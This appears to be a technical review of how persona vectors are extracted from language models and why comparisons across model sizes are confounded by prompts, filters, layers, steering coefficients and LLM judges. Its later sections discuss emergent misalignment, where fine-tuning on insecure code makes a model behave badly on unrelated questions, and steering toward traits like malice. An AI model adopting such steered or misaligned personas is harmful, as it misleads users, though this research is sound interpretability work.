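# Measurement confounds in persona-vector extraction when comparing models of different sizes

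## How a persona vector is extracted and what is compared across model sizes

A persona vector is a direction in a language model's activations that represents a character trait, such as sycophancy, humour or malice. To find one, researchers have the model answer the same questions twice, once under instructions to show the trait and once under instructions to avoid it or show its opposite. The vector is the average activation over the answers that show the trait minus the average over those that don't. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025. Other groups now use these vectors to measure a trait, by checking how far a model's activations lie along the direction, and to change it, by adding the direction to the activations while the model writes.

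Much of this work uses small models, for practical reasons. *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) used a model with 3 billion parameters (3B; parameters are the numbers that training sets) partly because it responded fast enough for a live interface. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026), searching the layers and strengths for a single trait in an 8B model took nearly ten hours on one graphics processor. The models that most people talk to are much larger, so researchers want to know whether what they find inside small models holds in larger ones. *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt it. The study induced personality traits in five Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 14B, using single neurons instead of persona vectors. The effect on reasoning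 tests was largest at 7B and much smaller at 14B, while the effect on instruction-following stayed high at every size. Yet most studies of internal representations examine one model or a narrow range of sizes, as *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) points out.

### Layers, the residual stream and the hidden dimension

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vector passes through a series of layers, each of which computes an update from that vector and those of earlier tokens, then adds it to the vector. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and the activation at a given layer is the vector after that layer's update. The model uses the last token's vector after the final layer to compute a probability for every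 possible next token, picks one, and repeats the process with that token added to the text.

The hidden dimension is the number of coordinates in the residual stream. It is the same at every layer of a model but differs between models. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers and a hidden dimension of 4,096. The Gemma 2 model in *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) has 42 layers and a hidden dimension of 3,584. Larger models usually have more layers and a larger hidden dimension, but these two models show that the two need not increase together.

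Researchers cannot subtract a persona vector with 3,584 coordinates from one with 4,096, or measure the angle between them, because the vectors have different dimensions. Even when two models have the same width, separate training runs give the coordinates unrelated meanings, so comparing the vectors directly would first require fitting a map between the two spaces. Researchers usually compare a single number computed inside each model instead.

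### From a trait description to a vector

For empathy, for example, Karny and colleagues wrote two opposing system prompts (standing instructions placed before the conversation). In one, they told the model to respond with deep understanding and reflect the other person's emotions. In the other, they told it to stay detached and keep to facts. Under each prompt, they asked the model how it would support a close friend who had just lost a job.

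Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) restate the original method for generating the prompts and responses used in extraction in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*. A strong language model receives a description of the trait and writes five pairs of contrastive system prompts, forty questions likely to bring the trait out, and a scoring guide. Twenty of the questions are used for extraction and the other twenty for later tests. The model under study answers each extraction question ten times under each prompt, giving 1,000 responses for each side of the contrast.

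Another language model, often GPT-4.1-mini, then acts as a judge and scores each response from 0 to 100 for how strongly it shows the trait. Researchers keep a response only if its score fits its prompt, typically 50 or more if the prompt asked for the trait and less than 50 if it asked for the opposite. Many also apply a coherence filter, in which the judge scores whether the text makes sense and researchers discard responses below a threshold, often also 50.

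Without a filter, the averages include responses that have little to do with the trait. Kocielnik and colleagues also built a simplified variant with no judge. In that variant, OLMo-3-7B's responses to a question about its free afternoons opened with a disclaimer that an AI has no personal experiences, whether the prompt called for a bold or a cautious character. Both responses stayed in the averages.

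For every response that survives, the researchers record the residual stream at each response token and average over the tokens, which leaves one vector per response and layer. Zeng and colleagues write the last step as

$$v_\ell=\frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x\in D^+}h_\ell(x)\;-\;\frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x\in D^-}h_\ell(x)$$

where $h_\ell(x)$ is the averaged activation of response $x$ at layer $\ell$, $D^+$ is the set of trait-showing responses and $D^-$ the set of trait-free ones. The result $v_\ell$ is the persona vector at that layer. Since the calculation yields one candidate per layer, someone has to choose. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, follow the original recipe and take the layer where steering works best.

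To read a trait, researchers project an activation $a$ onto the vector:

$$p=\frac{a\cdot v_\ell}{\lVert v_\ell\rVert}$$

The dot product multiplies the two lists coordinate by coordinate and sums the results, and the division removes the effect of the persona vector's length. The result, called the projection, is the component of the activation along the trait direction. Steering replaces $h_\ell$ with $h_\ell+\alpha v_\ell$ while the model writes. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the strength of the steering, and a negative value steers the model away from the trait.

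### How implementations differ

Later studies keep the difference of means but change many of the other steps. Sun and Zhang (2026), who build altruism and forgiveness vectors for Qwen2.5-7B in *Persona Vectors in Games*, filter on the trait score alone, as do Karny and colleagues. Wu and Henriksson (2026), in *Persona Matters*, and Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, apply both trait and coherence thresholds. Wu and Henriksson attribute both thresholds to the original recipe. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) applies the recipe to models of 1.5B, 8B and 14B. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) takes activations from the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything.

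| Implementation | Prompts and questions | Filter | Source of the activations | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original recipe, according to Kocielnik and colleagues | 5 pairs, 40 questions (half for extraction), 10 responses each | trait; also coherence, according to Wu and Henriksson | response average | most effective, according to Feng and colleagues |
| Variant by Kocielnik and colleagues | 5 pairs, 12 questions, 1 response each | none | response average | middle band |
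| Karny and colleagues | 5 pairs, 40 questions, 1 response each | trait | response average | searched |
| Sun and Zhang | 5 pairs, 50 questions | trait | response average | fixed at 20 |
| Wu and Henriksson | 5 pairs, 20 questions | trait and coherence | response average | fixed near mid-depth |
| Moskvoretskii and colleagues | 5 phrasings, 20 questions | trait and coherence | response average | fixed at 16 or 20 |
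| *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* | about 200 responses kept per condition | trait and coherence | end of prompt | one vector per layer |

The number of responses matters because a mean over few responses is noisy. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* tests this on Llama 2 7B with 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, comparing vectors from small samples with a reference vector from 500 pairs. For most sets the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, passed 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150. Free-text answers vary more than a choice between A and B, so they may well need larger samples. Moskvoretskii and colleagues start from 100 generations per persona, before any filtering. If a small model loses half its responses to the filter and a large one loses almost none, the small model's vector will be the noisier of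 the two, whatever the trait. (The wording of the prompts changes the direction as well.)

How much the model's own writing affects the vector depends on where researchers take the activations. An average over the response depends on what the model wrote, and so partly on its skill, whereas an activation from the end of the prompt depends on how the model processed the instruction. Karny and colleagues build the vector from response averages but project the activation at the last token of a system prompt onto it. They noticed that shorter prompts scored higher than longer ones with the same meaning, a difference unrelated to personality.

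Choosing the layer by a fixed rule takes less compute than searching for it, but a search is fairer. Zeng and colleagues found that steering most often worked best at layer 20 in Qwen3-8B and at layer 15 in gpt-oss-20b, so fixing layer 20 for both would test only Qwen3-8B at its best layer. Even a search can be applied unequally across models. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* describes a search for the layer with the strongest trait expression at a coherence score of at least 50. The search covered every layer of the 1.5B model but only the even-numbered layers of the 8B and 14B models, and it used the same coefficient, 2.0, in all three.

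### Four numbers for the strength of a trait

A claim that sycophancy is stronger in a 14B model than in a 1.5B model could be based on the length of the persona vector, the projection of the model's ordinary responses onto that vector, the behavioural gain from steering, or the separation between trait-showing and trait-free responses. All four measures are in use, and they can give conflicting results.

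The length $\lVert v_\ell\rVert$ is the distance between the two average activations, so it needs no measurement beyond the extraction. On its own, it is poor evidence about a trait when comparing models, because it also depends on the scale of each model's residual stream, which can differ greatly. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports sentiment vectors whose lengths differ by three orders of magnitude between Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models, although the hidden dimensions were 2,560, 2,560 and 3,072. A longer vector also does not reliably have a larger effect. *Steerable but Not Decodable* examines function vectors, which represent a task instead of a trait. Those from Gemma were 15 to 30 times as long as those from Mistral, and in five of six models the correlation between a vector's length and its effect was close to zero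 or weakly negative.

The projection of ordinary responses, given without a trait instruction, is meant to show how far the model leans towards the trait by default, but it is unclear what value counts as neutral. Sun and Zhang found that Qwen2.5-7B's ordinary answers had about the same projection on the altruism vector as its answers under selfish instructions. They suggest that the model may be self-interested by default, or that the vector may capture altruism without capturing its opposite. The projection alone does not show which explanation is correct. Sun and Zhang also leave out the division by $\lVert v_\ell\rVert$, so their figures also grow with the length of the vector. Even with the division, a projection is still in the units of one model's residual stream.

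Behavioural gain is the judge's trait score with steering minus the score without it. It has the advantage of measuring what the model writes, but it depends on the baseline trait level, which is how strongly the model shows the trait with no instruction and no steering. Feng and colleagues raised the score for carelessness from 2.8 to 96.2 with a coefficient of 2, while the same coefficient moved dependability from 93.5 to 92.7. The dependability score had little room to rise, so the difference in gain doesn't show that the model is careless by nature or lacks dependability. A low gain can also mean that the model resists being steered toward the trait, as with self-interest, which rose only from 7.7 to 20.8.

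Gain also depends on the size of the added vector. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) warns that a raw coefficient cannot be compared directly across layers or models, because the scale of the residual stream differs between them. Wu and Henriksson nevertheless used unscaled vectors and a coefficient of 2.0 in Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b, "for comparability". On a scale from 0 to 1, steering towards a trait shifted the quality of answers by an average of 0.172 in the 4B model and 0.021 in the 32B model, about an eightfold difference. Model size may explain the difference, but so could an added vector that was smaller relative to the 32B model's activations, and the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. Moskvoretskii and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by scaling the vector to length one and multiplying it by a fixed fraction of the residual norm (the typical length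 of the residual-stream vector at that layer), so their coefficient expresses relative strength.

Separation compares the gap between two groups of responses with the spread inside each group. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* gives it as

$$d'=\frac{|\bar p^{+}-\bar p^{-}|}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\left(s_+^2+s_-^2\right)}}$$

where $\bar p^{+}$ and $\bar p^{-}$ are the mean projections of the trait-showing and trait-free responses, and $s_+^2$ and $s_-^2$ are their variances. If every activation in a model doubled, the numerator and the denominator would both double and $d'$ would not change, which makes it a better candidate for comparison than length or raw projection. The two are closely related, though. For the responses that went into the vector, the gap between the mean projections is exactly $\lVert v_\ell\rVert$, so separation is the vector's length divided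 by the spread along it.

Calculating separation on the same responses used to extract the vector inflates the result. Suppose two groups of $n$ responses differ only by chance, and their activations have $d$ independent, equally noisy coordinates. Along the difference of their means, the groups will still appear to be about $\sqrt{2d/n}$ standard deviations apart. With 100 responses per group and no trait present, that is roughly 9 for a hidden dimension of 4,096 and 13 for 8,192. Real activations vary mainly along far fewer directions, so the inflation should be much smaller, but it probably still favours wider models. Using fresh responses, such as answers to the half of the questions held back from extraction, removes this inflation.

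There is fairly good evidence that these measures do not always move together, though it comes from different models and tasks. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) covers 50 behaviours and reports no meaningful relation between the size of the activation difference and the trait score that steering achieved. In the 36 multiple-choice sets on Llama 2 7B, however, greater separation was associated with stronger steering. The two results are compatible because separation takes account of spread and the size of the difference does not. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) describes directions for the Big Five personality traits that were useful for detecting a trait but whose effect in steering depended heavily on context. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that the share of responses showing a trait on request did not follow the steering effect. Vectors from checkpoints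 where this share was low could steer as strongly as vectors from later checkpoints.

Behavioural gain also depends on how it is measured. In a game where the model decides how much to repay someone it has harmed, Sun and Zhang found that the judge's altruism rating tripled under steering, while the amount offered rose by only 50%.

So a statement about size is only as good as the case that its number means the same thing in every model. For gain, that requires a comparable push at a comparable layer, with similar room for the score to rise. For projection it requires a common unit and a common zero. Zeng and colleagues are careful here: they call their contrasts between Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b exploratory, because the two models differ in family and post-training as well as in scale. A series of sizes from one family removes some of that difference, but none of the following ways in which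 size can enter the measurement itself:

- **Prompts:** a smaller model may follow a trait instruction less fully, or follow only some wordings of it.
- **Judge:** its errors may depend on how fluently a model writes.
- **Filter:** it may remove more responses, or different ones, from one model than from another.
- **Difference of means:** the number of surviving responses, the hidden dimension and the residual norm all affect the vector.
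- **Layer:** the same layer number, or the same fraction of depth, may suit one model and not another.
- **Steering coefficient:** one raw value can be a light push in one model and a heavy one in another.
- **Baseline trait level:** a model that already shows the trait has little left to gain.
- **Trait label:** vectors with the same name may capture different behaviour.

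## Emotion vectors in small models: how prompts and source text change the result

If a model only partly follows an instruction to be cruel, its responses will be less cruel and the resulting persona vector will be shorter than with full compliance. The measurement of the trait then depends partly on how well the model follows instructions. Researchers can check how much this matters by extracting the same concept twice, once while the model writes and once while it only reads. Two studies from April 2026 do this for emotions in small language models. Both build on work at Anthropic that found directions for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much larger model.

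### Writing an emotional story and reading one

*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) extracts vectors for 20 emotions, including calm, hostile, loving and sad, by two methods. In the generation method, the model writes ten stories per emotion from five prompt templates. Jeong takes the activation halfway through each story at the middle layer, averages over the stories, subtracts the average for neutral stories and scales the result to length one. This is close to the persona-vector recipe without the judge and the filter. In the comprehension method, the model reads three prepared passages per emotion, and Jeong takes the activation at the last token. The model doesn't need to follow an instruction in this method because it only reads.

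Jeong measures how distinct the emotions are within a model by averaging the cosine similarity over all pairs of its 20 emotion vectors. A lower average means the vectors point in more distinct directions. This measure differs from the separation $d'$, which compares two groups of responses. In the table, base models have only learned to predict text, while instruct models have had further training to follow instructions.

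| Model | Type | Generation | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | base | not reported | 0.598 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | instruct | 0.357 | 0.665 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | base | 0.633 | 0.668 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | instruct | 0.441 | 0.596 |
| Mistral 7B | base | 0.439 | 0.597 |
| Mistral 7B | instruct | 0.442 | 0.601 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | base | 0.531 | 0.630 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | instruct | 0.493 | 0.606 |

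Generation gave a lower cosine than comprehension in all seven models with both measurements. It also varied more across models, from 0.357 to 0.633, compared with 0.596 to 0.668 for comprehension. Jeong suggests that comprehension measures a fairly fixed property of how a model understands text, and that generation also measures how actively the model brings an emotion into its writing. Llama 3.2 3B fits this explanation, since the instruct version's cosine was 0.192 below the base version's with generation but only 0.072 below with comprehension. The other two families offer less support, since the corresponding gaps were 0.038 and 0.024 in Llama 3.1 8B and close to zero in Mistral.

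Another, simpler reason for the narrow range is that every model read the same passages, whereas each wrote its own stories. The high cosines are not evidence that the models confuse emotions. All 20 vectors are computed by subtracting the same neutral average, so any error in that average enters every vector. If the text contained no emotional signal and all the averages were equally noisy, the mean cosine would be about 0.5.

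Jeong found no consistent effect of size on how distinct a model's emotions were. Under generation, the Llama 8B base model had more distinct emotions than the 3B base model (0.531 against 0.633, where lower means more distinct), but the 8B instruct model had less distinct ones than the 3B instruct model (0.493 against 0.441). A researcher would therefore reach opposite conclusions about the effect of size depending on whether they tested only base models or only instruct models.

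The evidence that generation works better is weaker than it appears from the statistics. Jeong's significance test covers only SmolLM2 and compares averages that each leave out one story or passage, so the averages share most of their data. Jeong also used deterministic decoding, in which a model always picks the most probable next token. The same prompt therefore gives the same story, so the ten stories from five templates probably include only five different ones.

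The vectors still seem to represent emotions. When Jeong steered nine models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters, a separate emotion classifier detected the intended change in 37 of 40 scenarios.

### How much the settings matter

*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) re-examined the difference between writing and reading in the instruct versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The earlier study had run the smaller models with 16-bit weights, but these two with 8-bit weights because memory was limited. Its comparison of sizes was therefore also a comparison of numerical precision.

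For each extraction, Jeong made a table of the distance between every pair of emotions, then computed the rank correlation between tables. A correlation of 1 means two extractions put the pairs in the same order, from most to least similar, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The comparison also works for models with different hidden dimensions, because each table uses only distances within one model.

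| What differs between the two extractions | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Reading or writing, both with 16-bit weights | 0.091 | 0.355 |
| Eight settings of the generation method | 0.019 | 0.033 |
| 16-bit or 8-bit weights, same generation settings | 0.215 | 0.527 |
| Reading with 16-bit weights or writing with 8-bit weights | 0.409 | 0.325 |

The eight settings include the number of prompts, the number of samples, the layer, the token position and the baseline. Changing them together left almost no agreement, so two groups could both report "generation-based extraction" and find unrelated geometry in the same model. I would not attribute this to the prompts alone. Jeong did not vary the settings one at a time, and one of the two configurations used a single sample per emotion, so noise may account for much of the disagreement. The paper describes that configuration as 8-bit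 in the text but 16-bit in a figure. Only 16-bit fits the results, since otherwise the second and third rows would be the same comparison.

In Mistral, the results from reading with 16-bit weights agreed better with those from writing with 8-bit weights than with those from writing with 16-bit weights, even though the 16-bit pair differs in fewer ways. The effects evidently do not simply add up, and a single correlation between two studies is not enough to identify its cause. Jeong therefore limits the earlier study's finding, that generation separates emotions better, to that study's settings.

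The precision result may be the most useful one for comparing models of different sizes. Larger models need more memory, so a researcher who uses 8-bit weights only where necessary will use them only for the largest models, which confounds precision with size. Running every model at the same precision avoids this, even if it means leaving out the largest.

### Similar geometry from 1.5B to 8B

The same study then compared emotion geometry across the base and instruct versions of six models with 1B to 8B parameters. Jeong used 16-bit weights and the comprehension method throughout, with the same 20 emotions plus neutral. Rank correlations between the instruct versions of five of the six models ranged from 0.74 to 0.92. The highest was between Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, the two models whose order in the generation results depended on instruction tuning. So when these models process identical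 text, their emotion geometries are nearly the same despite the difference in size.

Part of that agreement may come from the passages. If the passages for two emotions shared vocabulary or an ending, every model would place those emotions close together. Giving each model a different set of passages would test this.

The sixth model, Gemma 3 1B, agreed less with the others, at 0.53 to 0.63 for the instruct version and about 0.2 for the base version. Jeong attributes this to anisotropy, the tendency of a model's activations to point in similar directions regardless of the text. Twenty neutral sentences had a mean cosine of 0.997 in the Gemma base model and 0.491 in Mistral 7B Instruct. Jeong recommends treating cosine comparisons as unreliable above about 0.95. Rescaling each table to allow for anisotropy does not help, because it leaves the ranks unchanged.

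Anisotropy fell steeply as the hidden dimension grew (rank correlation −0.88 across the twelve models), so cosines between raw activations would show a size trend even if emotions played no part. The spread of distances between emotions also fell with size. Jeong concludes that larger models differentiate emotions more sharply, but elsewhere treats a wide spread as the sign of differentiation, which would imply the opposite. I would not draw either conclusion from only six pairs of related models.

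Anisotropy may also affect readings under steering. When Jeong steered base models at similar relative strengths, the projection onto the happiness vector rose by 16 in Llama 3.2 3B and by 7,591 in Gemma 3 1B. Jeong attributes such differences mostly to anisotropy rather than to stronger emotion representations, but a larger residual norm in Gemma would have the same effect.

### How instruction-following can look like a stronger trait

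Suppose that the trait is the only difference between the two groups of responses, that $s_+$ and $s_-$ are the groups' average trait scores, and that each point of trait score moves the activation by $u$. The persona vector is then

$$v=(s_+-s_-)\,u$$

If a small model's trait scores average 60 under the instruction to show the trait and 40 under the opposite instruction, while a larger model's average 95 and 5, the differences are 20 and 90 points. The larger model's vector will then be 4.5 times as long, even if each point of trait score corresponds to the same shift in activation in both models. Separation between the groups will also be greater, unless the spread within them grows as much. The usual filter at 50 does not prevent this, because weak responses still pass if they fall on the correct side of the threshold.

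Scaling the vectors to length one does not remove the problem, because the trait-showing and trait-free responses remain further apart in the larger model. Dividing the gap in activations by the gap in trait scores is a better correction, since it estimates the length of $u$. This relies on the judge scoring both models equally well. Researchers could also select responses from both models with matching trait scores.

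Larger models plausibly do respond more to the same persona prompt, and there is some direct evidence from vision-language models, which take images as well as text. *Persona Lenses* (Shin, 2026) gave such models a description of a person and a screenshot of a web page with numbered tags, and asked them to list which tags the person would look at and for how long. Each description had two versions that differed in one phrase, such as "Passionate about Sports" and "Averse about Sports". The persona effect is the share of viewing time on the sports section in the passionate version minus the share in the averse version.

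On sports, the effect was 0.076 in a 4B model, 0.191 in a 9B model and 0.296 in a 32B model. Fashion and finance also showed large increases from 4B to 32B. The 4B and 32B models are both from the Qwen3-VL family, while the 9B model is from a newer generation, so the cleaner comparison is between 4B and 32B.

Shin then replaced topic names on the pages with neutral labels, so that a heading such as "Sports" became "Latest", but kept the headlines, product names and photographs. The sports effect fell to −0.001 for the 4B model, 0.092 for the 9B model and 0.073 for the 32B model. The gap between 4B and 32B on sports shrank by two thirds, from 0.220 to 0.074, and across the three topics the 32B model lost about 70% of its effect. Much of the apparent advantage of size seems to have come from connecting a word in the description with the same word on the page. Shin ran this analysis after seeing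 the main data, which calls for some caution, but the drop is large and appears in all three topics. Without the topic names, the 32B model still beat the 4B model on every topic, but the 9B model beat the 32B model on sports and finance.

Another of Shin's experiments suggests that the 4B model could make more use of the persona than its first answers showed. When the models first wrote a note about what the person would look at, the sports effect rose by 0.288 at 4B and by 0.146 at 32B. With the note, the 4B model came close to the 32B model without one. However, the models then also reacted to details that should not affect viewing, such as an interest in knitting.

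Some properties of a prompt affect small models no more than large ones. When Shin added 278 attributes to each description, the sports effect fell by about half in both the 4B and the 32B model.

None of this involves persona vectors, and viewing time is very different from sycophancy or malice. But contrastive system prompts often name the trait, and the extraction questions are designed to elicit it, so a larger model could benefit from the same kind of word matching. Extracting a second vector from prompts that describe the behaviour without naming the trait would show how much of any difference between the larger and smaller models' results depends on the name.

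### Changing the prompts for a single model

If vectors depended heavily on the exact prompts, even a fair comparison between two models would be hard to interpret. Feng and colleagues tested one source of variation by changing which model wrote the contrastive system prompts. They steered LLaMA-3-8B each time and scored it on PersonalityBench, a test of personality control. The mean score was 9.60 with prompts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 9.28, 9.05 and 8.93 with prompts from three progressively smaller Qwen2.5 models. A plain personality prompt without steering scored 8.39, and an older steering method scored 8.20.

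Feng and colleagues conclude that the method is robust to the choice of prompt writer. This is fair in that even the weakest writer produced useful vectors, but the gain over plain prompting fell by more than half, from 1.21 points to 0.54. So if each model in a comparison wrote its own prompts, small models would probably get worse vectors just because they write weaker prompts. Using one strong model to write all the prompts removes this problem, though small models may still follow them less fully.

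Moskvoretskii and colleagues also varied the format of the text, using three formats to extract an "evil" vector from the base version of OLMo-3-7B. In the description format, the prompt describes a character named Alex and the model continues a sentence about what Alex would do. In the dialogue format, the model writes Alex's next turn in a conversation, and in the narration format it continues a story. The last two formats also include examples of the behaviour.

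All three vectors steered the model, usually in formats other than their own too. Averaged over the three test formats, the description vector raised the trait score by 12.8 points, the narration vector by 12.2 and the dialogue vector by 9.9. On dialogue, the narration vector raised the score by 25.5 points, more than the dialogue vector's 18.8. The effect was statistically significant for every combination of vector and test format except the dialogue vector tested on narration.

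Yet the cosine similarity between any two of the vectors was below 0.5. These results are compatible because, if two unit vectors have a cosine of 0.45, a push along one also moves the activation 45% as far along the other. The vectors could share a component for the trait while each also contains something specific to its format, or they could emphasise different kinds of evil.

Noise may also have lowered the cosines. With the description format, 72% of the generated pairs passed the filter, compared with 28% for narration and 14% for dialogue. If each format started from 100 generations, as in the study's main experiments, the dialogue average would include only about 14 responses. Since the format alone changed the yield fivefold in one model, it may also affect how much noisier a small model's vector gets.

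Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that replacing the judge barely changed the directions, with cosines of at least 0.93 for all four traits they studied. The low agreement between formats appeared in Apertus-8B as well as OLMo-3. Together with the results of Feng and colleagues, these findings suggest that steering success is fairly robust to changes in the prompts, but the exact direction is much less so. A claim that a trait can be steered in both a small and a large model therefore needs less control over the prompts than a claim about the length or angle of its vectors.

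### Reading one response behind two opposite prompts

A more thorough remedy is to use the same text on both sides of the contrast. Nadaf did this with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct (48 layers, hidden dimension 5,120) in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (July 2026). In emergent misalignment, training a model on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. Nadaf investigated whether the model already had an internal structure for a reckless character before any such training.

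The model first writes a response under a neutral system prompt. Nadaf then feeds it that response twice, once after a prompt that presents the speaker as reckless and once after one that presents the same speaker as cautious. The response tokens are identical, so any difference in their activations must come from the prompt. Nadaf averages this difference over the response, repeats the process for many pairs and keeps the four directions that best account for the differences, which gives a small subspace instead of a single persona vector.

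Nadaf built such a subspace in each of four domains, including code and sports. The subspaces had an average overlap of 0.513 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with less than 0.001 for random subspaces. Subspaces built from contrasts in writing style overlapped even more (0.801), so consistency across domains does not by itself identify a persona. But the shared persona subspace overlapped the shared style subspace by only 0.182 and the topic subspace by 0.097, so most of it is neither style nor topic.

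The subspace also affects behaviour. When Nadaf removed it from the activations throughout training on bad data, the share of broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, whereas removing a random subspace left it at 27.5%. The subspace partly overlaps the direction for the model's usual assistant character, with a mean cosine of 0.565, but the result held after Nadaf removed the overlap. The model also stopped showing the narrow bad behaviour it was trained on, so the intervention may have removed its ability to play any bad character.

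This extraction method is useful for comparing models of different sizes because it needs no judge or filter, so every model can contribute the same number of responses. It also does not depend on how well a model acts out the trait in its writing. However, Nadaf's responses came from the model under study, and two models would write different ones. A fair comparison should give every model the same fixed responses, although models may still split the text into different tokens.

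The method does not control how strongly each model responds to the framing. A hundred tokens into a sensible answer, one model may still represent the speaker as reckless while another has largely returned to its usual assistant character. A larger model might represent the framing for longer, or it might drop it sooner because the answer doesn't sound reckless. Either could change the length of the difference vector, and it is hard to guess which effect would be larger. Nadaf studied only one model and so could not find out.

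The prompts also still differ in their wording. The style contrasts produced consistent differences in activations even though the response was the same each time, so activations can evidently reflect the instructions in the prompt even when the response does not. For a persona, a difference in activations could mean that the model represents the speaker as reckless, or only that the word "reckless" appeared in the prompt.

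Researchers could test some of this by measuring the difference separately for early and late response tokens, to see whether the framing fades faster in one model than in another. They could also let each model answer freely under the same two prompts and report the trait scores alongside the size of the difference. If the larger model shows both a bigger difference on identical text and a bigger gap in trait scores between its own answers, a stronger response to the prompt would explain both results without a stronger representation of the trait.

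## Scoring answers from models of different sizes: errors of the judge

Dividing the gap in activations by the gap in trait scores corrects for uneven instruction-following only if the judge scores every model's answers with equal accuracy. The filter at 50 and any comparison of steering gains rely on the same assumption. This assumption can fail because the judge's scores are coarse or because it makes more mistakes on one model's answers than on another's.

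### Ten scores and a cut-off at 30

Nadaf's study of Qwen2.5-14B shows how coarse a judge's scores can be. The judge, the larger Qwen2.5-72B, rated each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. Nadaf counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. On 2,100 answers from models fine-tuned on bad data, the judge used only ten different alignment scores, all multiples of five. More than four fifths of the answers scored either 20, which is low enough to count as misaligned, or 30, which isn't.

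The misalignment rate was therefore close to the share of answers that the judge scored 20. If a slightly stricter judge had given 20 instead of 30 to another tenth of the answers, the rate would have risen by 10 percentage points, while the mean alignment score would have fallen by only 1 point out of 100. Nadaf switched to mean scores for these experiments after a simulation with the same coarse scores showed that differences in the mean were reliable and the rate was fragile.

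For the study as a whole, Nadaf relied mainly on a measure that needs no new scores. For each of $n$ test prompts $q_i$, there is a misaligned continuation $a_i^+$ and an aligned one $a_i^-$ of similar length. The log-probability margin is

$$M=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\log p(a_i^+\mid q_i)-\log p(a_i^-\mid q_i)\right]$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model assigns to the continuation. The margin rises as the misaligned continuations become more likely relative to the aligned ones, and it can register changes too small to affect what the judge writes. For example, models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, according to the judge. For models trained on the same code presented as teaching material, the figure was 4.5% to 8.0%, although earlier work had found insecure code to be the more harmful. With the margin, the first training step on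 insecure code had a slightly but consistently larger effect than the first step on the teaching version.

The margin still depends on the judge's labels of which continuations were misaligned. Comparing it across model sizes would also require care, because Nadaf's continuations came from fine-tuned versions of the same 14B model, and a 1.5B model might assign all of them low probability. The scale of the margin probably depends on how well a model predicts text in general. Changes in the margin within each model are therefore likely to be more informative than its level.

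In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of the cut-off directly by rescoring the same answers under different rules. The table's first column gives each model's fine-tuning data, and the percentages are misalignment rates.

| Fine-tuning data | Judge | Below 30 counts | 30 or below counts | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | GPT-4o mini | 26.87% | 42.00% | 32.71% |
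| Unpopular aesthetic tastes | GPT-4o mini | 3.72% | 9.62% | 5.88% |
| Unpopular aesthetic tastes | GPT-5 mini | 8.02% | 12.87% | not available |
| Harmless scatological answers | GPT-4o mini | 3.15% | 6.78% | 4.52% |
| Harmless scatological answers | GPT-5 mini | 5.18% | 7.18% | not available |

Whether a score of exactly 30 counted as misaligned changed the first rate by 15 percentage points. Under the stricter rule, replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini more than doubled the rate for aesthetic tastes. The weighted score averages all the scores the judge could have written, weighted by their probabilities. It rarely equals exactly 30, so both rules give the same rate when this score is used.

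Studies differ in such details. For example, Nadaf accepts a coherence score of exactly 50, while Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, requires more than 50. The filter used in persona-vector extraction has the same weakness. A judge that tends to give round scores may well give 50 to many responses that show the trait weakly, and a model that only partly follows the trait instruction will write more of them. Keeping or dropping responses that score exactly 50 could then change a small model's vector more than a large model's.

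### When the judge's errors cancel

If a judge rates every answer 5 points too high, the difference between two models' mean scores stays the same. For rates, the effect depends on two properties of the judge. Sensitivity is the share of trait-showing answers that the judge recognises as such, and specificity is the share of trait-free answers that it recognises as trait-free. If $p$ is the true rate of the trait, then

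$$\text{observed rate}=\text{sensitivity}\times p+(1-\text{specificity})\times(1-p)$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the example of a judge that misses 10% of true cases and wrongly flags 30% of the others. With that judge, a model that never shows the behaviour appears to show it 30% of the time. The observed rate is too high whenever the true rate is below 75%, and too low above that.

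If sensitivity and specificity are the same for two models, the observed difference is the true difference multiplied by

$$J=\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1$$

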